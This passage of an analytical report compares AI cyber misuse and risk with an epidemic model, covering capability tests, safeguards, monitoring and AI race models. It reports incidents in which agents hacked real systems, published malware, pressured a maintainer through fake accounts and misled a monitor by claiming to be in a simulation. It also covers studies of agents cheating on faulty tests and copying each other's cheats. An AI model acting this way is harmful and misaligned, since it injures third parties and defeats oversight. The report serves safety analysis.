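| Complete takeovers | 3 of 10 runs | None | All 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Median time | – | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | – | $429 | $168 |

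OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting past them. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The security firm Irregular found a smaller advance in its tests on real products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

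Growth at this speed weakens a head start in a way that the simple model leaves out, because a defender can repair every flaw that one AI model finds and still be open to attack by the next. Partners who used Mythos Preview could repair only the flaws it was able to find. Google had been a Glasswing partner since April, but in OpenAI's own tests, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while attacking V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages.

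The safeguards improved as well. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. OpenAI had strengthened its protections because the model was more dangerous, so here the safeguard became more effective as the possible harm grew.

It probably did not improve enough to keep the residual harm from growing. Without safeguards, the chance of success on a network like Zero Energy rose from close to zero to close to 100% between the two models, far more than fivefold. The comparison is rough because such an attack takes many answers to complete and OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals.

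### Attackers choose the weakest protection

A virus spreads through chance contact, so masks on half the population prevent many infections. But an attacker who finds one AI model protected can switch to another, which makes partial protection much less effective.

Suppose attackers use ten equally capable models equally often, and the developers of nine of them install a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks. At this 90% adoption rate, the safeguard would stop 81% of all attacks if attackers kept using all ten equally, but none if they all moved to the tenth model.

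Models differ in ability, however, so switching can cost the attacker something. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds with the most capable model, and u the chance that it succeeds with the best unprotected one. Even a perfect safeguard on the most capable model can be no more effective than

1 − u/s

If the unprotected model succeeds half as often, the limit is 50%. The limit is zero for simple attacks, which both models carry out equally well, and 100% for attacks that only the most capable model can carry out.

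Staged release could therefore work better against graver attacks, even if no one repairs flaws faster, if those attacks require abilities that unprotected models lack. This is an exception to the head-start model, in which severity made no difference. It lasts only until an unprotected model gains those abilities.

The unprotected models are mostly open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run and change. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the leading closed models. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released about seven months earlier, then stalled.

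AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. After a gap of four to seven months, between 25% and 45% of known flaws would still be open with a k of 0.2, and between 1% and 9% with a k of 0.6. Frontier models' attack ability also grows considerably during the gap. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months.

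Once an open model has caught up with closed ones, its developer can no longer limit access or withdraw it. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after a few more requests. Cost was no obstacle either. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

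A developer of open models can try to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start, for instance by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers a model's success rate in attacks from 90% to 81%, which makes the measure 10% effective. It may be well worth doing, but most attacks would still succeed.

Attackers may also be able to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. In October, AISI tested the same kind of filtering in open protein-design models and found that it was effective but might not last through such training.

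### Attackers also choose their targets

The same problem arises among the organisations that attackers might break into. Suppose attackers can carry out ten successful attacks a month and can reach 100 equally exposed firms. If half of the firms adopt perfect protection, the attackers still complete ten attacks, now all on the other 50 firms, whose monthly risk rises from 10% to 20%. Total harm does not fall until more than 90 firms have protected themselves.

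Here each firm that protects itself raises the risk to the rest and gives them more reason to follow, whereas each new mask wearer lowers the risk to everyone else and so gives them less reason to wear one. Adoption could therefore rise quickly, but it would do no good overall until nearly every firm had joined in.

If attackers can attack all 100 firms, they don't need to choose among them. Protecting half of the firms then halves the harm, much as one might hope from a mask. AI agents bring attackers closer to this case by greatly reducing the resources each attempt takes. Attacks become more numerous, but the benefit of protection becomes more nearly proportional to the number of protected firms.

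### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. Experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

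Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out break-ins, which was written for people testing their own defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on closed models, using access bought from illegal resellers, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Both are forms of substitution, since the open models have few safeguards to get past and the resellers give access to people whom a developer might exclude.

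The two November statements are compatible, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses instead of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an AI agent in minutes. The absence of a wave of attacks through new flaws therefore does not show that staged release worked, because attackers may have had easier ways in that no repairs by Glasswing's partners would have closed.

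The autumn attacks nevertheless provide the best support for the epidemic finding in AI misuse. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This means ordinary measures such as installing updates promptly, controlling access and keeping records of activity. A firm that adopts them protects itself, as a mask wearer does, and as attacks become more frequent, the measures pay for themselves at more firms. Because AI agents can search so many targets at once, wider use of these measures should reduce the total number of successful attacks instead of just moving them elsewhere.

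However, this concerns the targets' security, not a safeguard on an AI model. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents even though the attacks were preventable, so many had not taken precautions that were already worth taking.

### Whether good practice stops the gravest attacks

"Nearly everything" is a share of attacks, and the few that remain could do most of the damage. The attacks the NCSC saw were also not the most capable possible. It noted that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and that the tools were noisy and so easy to detect. Future tools may be quieter. An agency also can't count attacks that nobody has noticed, and a skilled attacker targeting a power grid or a government would try hardest to avoid notice.

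The Zero Energy range provides the most direct evidence on how well good practice protects a network against a more capable attacker. Its builders had followed many of the recommended practices, but GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. Allowing for chance, the model's true success rate could be as low as about 78%, so the defences would stop it at most about 22% of the time. In April, AISI could say only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks.

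But good practice also includes detecting an intruder and responding, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours in a typical run, which would have given an alert security team time to notice. The extra access from the setup error makes the defences look weaker than they were, by an unknown amount. The result shows that hardening a network is not enough by itself to stop an unsafeguarded model of this class, though a hardened network with a team responding to intrusions might still stop one.

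The NCSC's advice became more urgent when AISI published the result, a week after its statement about the autumn attacks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in leading AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advised them to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In the head-start model, if defenders took one day on average to repair a flaw, only 0.1% of flaws would still be open after a week, so even a very short staged release would be highly effective against the flaws that its models had found.

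Operators of power stations and water systems may be the least able to update their systems so fast, since they often can't switch off the equipment. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but a later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

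Some of the attackers in the NCSC's reports used open models, and the leading open models that AISI tested in July trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. AISI cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. If the gap holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Access to it would not be limited to vetted users, and attackers could remove any safeguards it had.

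## Monitoring as protection against misuse and accidents

A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. Monitoring can protect against accidents as well as misuse, because an AI agent that breaks into a network leaves much the same traces whether or not someone told it to.

### From an alert to an intervention

Monitoring usually starts with an automated system, often another AI model, that flags suspicious activity. A person or a more thorough model then checks whether the alert is correct. If it is, the developer intervenes, for instance by blocking the next action, closing the account or warning the victim.

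All of these stages have to work. Suppose the automated system flags 90% of harmful sessions, reviewers recognise 80% of those, and the developer stops half of the recognised ones before the damage is done. The effectiveness of the monitoring is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

Flagging every harmful session would raise this only to 40%, but responding in time to every recognised one would raise it to 72%.

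Live monitors check an action before the agent carries it out and can block it, while offline monitors review the record afterwards. Anthropic tested both kinds on three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had also switched off its cyber safeguards for the exercise.

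The filters that come with Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, and the filters in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. New offline monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, caught two and missed the one that worried Anthropic most. These results may overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic already knew what the attacks looked like.

### Why long attacks are easier to notice

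Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each harmful action, independently of the others. The chance that it notices at least one of n actions is

1 − 0.95^n

The chance of detection is 40% after 10 actions and 99% after 100. If more severe harms take more actions, the same monitor catches a larger share of them. But the total harm from those it misses still rises unless the share it misses falls as fast as severity grows.

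Monitoring has one advantage over a safeguard that only refuses requests. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past many such safeguards, but each attempt gives a monitor another chance to detect the attacker.

The incident that the offline monitors missed shows how many chances a monitor can have to catch an attack. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get one. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of its package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

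Almost any of these steps could have raised an alarm. But the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the offline monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The same false explanation accounted for every action, much as a universal jailbreak works at every step of an attack.

Some evidence doesn't depend on what an agent writes. AISI's security team discovered a similar incident at the institute in July 2026 through unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Such evidence may become more important, since newer models are harder to oversee, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

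### Noticing in time

A monitor that notices an attack only after the damage is done can't prevent that damage, though it may help prevent the next attack. Suppose an attack takes 100 actions and does all its damage with the last. The table shows how the chance of stopping it falls as the response gets slower, assuming the same 5% chance of noticing each action.

| Actions the agent completes, from the flagged one onward, before the developer stops it | Chance of preventing the damage |
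|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 80 | 64% |
| 90 | 40% |
| 95 | 23% |
| 100 or more | 0% |

A fairly slow response can therefore still prevent most of the damage from a long attack if the damage comes at the end. It prevents much less if the damage builds up along the way, as when an agent copies records one after another. If each of the 100 actions does 1% of the damage, a monitor that blocks the flagged action itself prevents about 81% of the damage on average. With a delay of 50 actions, it prevents only about 32%.

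AI agents can do a lot in the time people take to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardened test network, so a team that checked alerts a day later would have been too late. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Several developers took far longer than that in 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which would still mean a delay of at least six weeks.

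Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Some of the delay may have been the government's, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays in Canberra.

The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, so the harm was probably small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the government did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, though *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Had the portal contained patients' records, the agent could have copied them weeks before the government knew it had anything to investigate.

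A developer may notice an attack late as well as report it late. One OpenAI agent spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

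A quick response is of little use if nobody notices the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors could use Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this access had already been possible for several weeks, so more than 99% of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

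AISI did better, but its security team noticed only on 28 July, three days after the agents it was testing began acting against real people and organisations. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm from them.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. So these cases are better evidence that organisations monitored too little than that monitoring doesn't work. They knew more about dangerous AI than almost anyone else and were testing models specifically for dangerous abilities, yet the danger alone had not led them to adopt this precaution.

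### Rare harms and false alarms

Graver harms may be easier to notice, but they are often rarer, which makes each alert less reliable. If a fraction p of sessions is harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction d of harmful sessions and f of harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The table shows what happens when the monitor flags every harmful session and only 0.1% of harmless ones.

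| Harmful sessions | Real alerts per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, reviewers face about a thousand false alarms for each real case. A service with 10 million sessions a day would produce about 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real. If each alert took five minutes to review, the developer would need about 100 full-time reviewers, who would have to stay alert even though almost everything they saw was harmless.

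Reviewing alerts could still be worthwhile. If each real case would cause $100 million of damage that reviewers could prevent, each review would prevent about $100,000 of damage on average, far more than five minutes of a reviewer's time is worth. The rarity of real cases mainly limits how quickly and thoroughly people can review alerts, and so affects whether monitoring is enough.

False alarms accumulate over long sessions, just as chances of detection do. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it flags almost 10% of harmless sessions that are 100 actions long. To flag only 0.1% of those sessions, it could flag only about one harmless action in 100,000. A developer that relies on long attacks being easier to detect therefore needs a monitor that very rarely flags harmless actions.

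A second automated check can greatly reduce the number of alerts reviewers have to read, but the monitoring as a whole then catches fewer real cases. Suppose the check removes 99% of the false alarms but also discards 10% of the real alerts. Per million sessions, this leaves ten false alarms and 0.9 real cases on average, so about one in 12 of the remaining alerts is real.

Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind to look for other cases like its three incidents. Anthropic says it searched about 481 million records of model activity, mostly from its own testing and training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records. Claude then reviewed all of them for harmful actions.

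The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged records. The other flagged records weren't strictly false alarms, because internet access is not harmful in itself, but they still needed review. At five minutes each, reviewing them by hand would have taken almost 400 people a year. Automated review makes monitoring on this scale possible, although Mythos 5's effect on the offline monitor shows that AI reviewers can be misled.

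It is hard to know how many cases the search missed. It found the four that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that missed a third of all such cases would still have a 20% chance of finding all four. The figures also don't measure how often customers misuse Claude, because the company was looking for attacks that its models had carried out during tests.

One of the four had taken place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had not covered it, so even a perfect reviewer could not have found it in that search.

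AISI took a different approach to the same problem in a July 2026 study of cheating by AI agents during tests of their hacking ability. Its automated monitor read each run in full, including the agent's reasoning. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Developers could likewise report an estimate of what their misuse monitoring misses, along with a count of what it finds.

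### Whether agents take more care when the harm is real

Monitors would have less to catch if AI agents became more careful as the danger grew, as people do in an epidemic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at AISI in October. They wanted to understand the worst part of the July incident, when Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the target uses). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

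Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examined Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and its cyber safeguards switched off.

On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They simulated the internet so that the model could not harm anyone. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful.

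With about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it attacked just as often as before, and even with 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% would be a large drop.

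In the epidemic model, more people protect themselves when they perceive a higher risk. Here, the agent's behaviour stayed the same even when its stated view of the harm changed. A direct order affected its behaviour much more, so the agent was more like a person who wears a mask only when required to than one who wears it out of fear.

Some evidence is more encouraging. When Anthropic made similar edits to the record of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, though weaker evidence made little difference. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when the edits suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

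These experiments varied whether the harm was real but did not vary its size. An agent might ignore a nuisance to one programmer and still refuse to shut down a hospital. But if stating that a victim is real has no effect, it would be unwise to assume that agents adjust their behaviour to finer differences in the stakes.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which offered a chance to attack an unrelated third party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party.

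| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low attack rate can have causes other than caution. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Models like these might attack more often as they become better at overcoming obstacles. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but they also suspected much more often that AISI was testing their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

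The differences between models are also large for less dramatic misconduct. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A firm that switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra would cut cheating in these scenarios by almost 99%, more than most monitors could achieve.

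A cheating rate doesn't measure damage, however. In its July study, AISI warned that the consequences could get worse even if models cheated no more often, because more capable models could find more harmful ways to cheat that are also harder to detect. The Decoder, which reported the warning, also says that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

### When cheating spreads from one agent to another

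In the four incidents Anthropic found, each agent was working alone. But agents that work in teams can copy each other, so harm can spread by contact, as a disease does.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, meaning the design and predictions were fixed before each one began. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most agents used one small OpenAI model.

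Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. If the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that avoids copying cheats in one setting may still copy them in another.

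Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid instructed one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

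Some of this cheating arose without contagion. In a network with 191 free agents, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats were not copies of its work. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, but none cheated when the record was empty. When the networks worked on a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

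These results resemble the spread of an infection, but they don't show the feedback that makes modest measures useful in the epidemic model. In that model, going without a mask becomes riskier as infections rise, so more people wear one. An agent that copies a cheat faces no such risk. Its code passes the test, and each accepted cheat makes the next agent more likely to cheat. Nothing in the experiments shows agents becoming more cautious as cheating spreads.

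In one experiment, catching nearly every cheat reduced further cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer checked each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents could still see the rejected cheats in the record, and 34% of those agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat. A monitor might do better if it removed cheats from the record before other agents could read them, which Vaid suggests testing.

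Timing also made a large difference to how well warnings worked. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In the large networks, where no submission was marked as accepted, warnings reduced the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30% to 12%, so they were about 60% effective.

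A warning is the nearest equivalent to a mask in these experiments, since it gives partial protection and only some members of a group use it. But Vaid decided which agents would post warnings and when. For the epidemic finding to apply, agents would have to post more warnings as cheating became more common or more harmful, even though they gain nothing from posting them.

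## Whether AI developers adopt more safeguards as the danger grows

Developers decide how long to test an AI model, who may use it first and how closely to monitor it. They are therefore the closest counterpart to the people in the epidemic model who decide whether to wear a mask. The epidemic finding applies to developers only if greater danger makes a safeguard more worthwhile for the developer that adopts it, even when its rivals don't adopt it.

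### A race in which safety is slower

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between teams that each want to be the first to dominate a field with AI. In each round, a team works either safely, at cost c and speed 1, or unsafely, at no extra cost and a higher speed s. The teams' current products earn a benefit b per round, which the teams share in proportion to their speed. The first team to complete W rounds' worth of work wins a large prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

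Working unsafely can also lead to a disaster that wipes out all the team's gains. The probability of disaster is p for a team that always works unsafely, p/2 for a team that does so half the time, and zero for a team that always works safely.

In the paper's main example of a short race, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If nobody can catch a team cutting corners, the formulas give these average payoffs per round.

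| Disaster risk, p | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| 70% | 51 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 50%, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% and 90%, a team no longer gains by cutting corners if its rival is safe. It still gains if its rival is unsafe, unless disaster is almost certain, because a safe team can't win against a faster rival.

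The race between AI developers differs from mask-wearing in a major way, because a developer that cuts corners takes away its rivals' reward for being careful. In the epidemic model, people without masks raise the level of infection, which gives everyone else more reason to wear one.

### The three zones

Teams in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe development spreads if it earns more, on average, against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, this happens if

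p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The teams are better off if all of them are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times faster, the two conditions give thresholds of 78% and 33%, which divide races into three zones.

- Below 33%, teams cut corners and earn more than if they all worked safely. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone.
- Between 33% and 78%, teams still cut corners, although they would all earn more by working safely. This is the dilemma zone.
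- Above 78%, the danger is great enough for teams to settle on safe development without regulation. This is the compliance zone.

The compliance zone gives the epidemic finding some support, since developers do become careful once the danger is high enough. But with two teams racing, they do so only when the chance of losing everything reaches 78%. More teams make it more likely that at least one will skip precautions and win. Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears as the number of teams rises. Applying their learning rule to the prize alone gives an upper threshold of about 88% for three teams, 94% for five and 98% for ten, while the lower threshold stays at 33%.

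Their results differ in a long race, where the prize is so distant that regular earnings matter more. Safe teams then usually do well, and the chance of getting caught deters much of the remaining corner-cutting. Han and colleagues even find cases in which teams are too cautious, but they measure welfare by what the teams earn. When they call unsafe development "collectively preferred", they mean that developers as a group earn more from it, regardless of its effect on everyone else.

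*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of such models, objects that most of them assume a winner-takes-all race, when laboratories can also share safety tests or agree to spread extraordinary profits more widely. If second place were worth more, a careful team would lose less by being slow.

### People who played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player version of the race online. Unsafe moves were again 1.5 times as fast and earned more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in the lead at the end won 100 points but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending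 on the group.

The researchers predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

Players responded more to each other. When the two were level and a player had just made a safe move, the player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and a player's choices depend on the whole history of the race, so the figures don't establish cause and effect.

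The payoffs may partly explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If one player instead makes a single unsafe move in those rounds, that player wins the whole prize, and with a maximum risk of 90% the chance of a setback is only 10%. The expected payoff is then about 99 points, compared with 103 if the maximum is 60%, so in both cases one unsafe move is much more rewarding than none. A developer may therefore reject total recklessness as too dangerous but still take one small shortcut at a time.

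The experiment held the competition constant and changed only the danger, so it can't show how much safer people would be without a rival. Its players also weren't running companies. Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for decision-makers in such games, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution. It tested seven models in the same race with two to five players. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later moves. The models' policies also differed greatly, and adding competitors had no consistent effect.

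### When the harm falls on others

In the race model, safe development protects the developer's own profits, much as a mask protects its wearer. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the race.

The model needs only a small extension to include them. Suppose that for every dollar the teams lose in a disaster, outsiders lose D dollars. With equal weight on everyone's losses, safe development is better overall if

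p > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + D)

With s at 1.5, the threshold falls from 33% to 3.3% if outsiders lose nine times as much as the teams, and to 0.33% if they lose 99 times as much. The teams still settle on safety only above 78%, because outsiders' losses don't affect the teams' payoffs. Greater harm to others therefore widens the dilemma zone without making developers more careful.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, raises a related objection to Jones's comparison of AI risk with Covid-19. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly reduced their own risk, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that reduces the risk of human extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that pay nothing.

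Chevalier suggests asteroid defence as a better comparison. A large asteroid could end civilisation, and it is hard to predict where a smaller one would hit. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015 and changed the path of a harmless one in 2022. Chevalier puts the annual risk of an asteroid destroying the country, or a substantial part of it, at about 2.4 in a million without this work, and guesses that the work has halved the risk. Over ten years, that reduction would save an expected 4,100 American lives. A generous estimate of the cost is $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark would justify spending ten times as much.

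This calculation leaves out the benefit to other countries. By Jones's standard, even a government that cared only about Americans should have spent about $30 billion, so indifference to foreigners can't explain the shortfall. Chevalier also suggests that the public may find very small risks hard to judge, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. But in a 2023 survey, 60% of US adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, which suggests that people do care. The asteroid case is therefore better evidence that countries underspend on rare catastrophes than that free-riding is the reason.

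Free-riding may be a greater problem with AI than with asteroid defence, because AI development is profitable. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained its own developers, other countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage. Most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence, but none of them profits from making a collision more likely.

### Liability, insurance and regulation

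One reply to Chevalier's objection is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The effect depends on how much a company can pay. The table shows how effective a safeguard must be to be worth using in the report's earlier example, where the harm has a probability of 1% a year and the safeguard costs $2 million a year.

| Harm size | For society as a whole | For a developer that bears 1% of the harm | For a fully liable developer that can pay at most $10 billion |
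|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | never | 20% |
| $10 billion | 2% | never | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 20% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% | 2% | 2% |

A developer that bears 1% of the harm acts as though the harm were a hundred times smaller. It still adopts the weaker safeguards as the danger grows, as people do in the epidemic model, but only once the harm is very large. Full liability removes this delay for harms up to $10 billion. Beyond that, the company has nothing more to lose, so a larger harm gives it no further reason to be careful. If the safeguard cost $200 million a year, this company would never choose it, even though the safeguard could save society up to $10 billion a year against the largest harm in the table.

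Compulsory insurance could encourage safeguards against harms that would cost somewhat more than the developer is worth, because an insurer with more money would have a reason to charge careful developers less. This works only if the insurer can afford the claims and can tell which developers are careful. No insurer could cover a loss of many trillions of dollars, and nobody would be alive to make a claim after human extinction.

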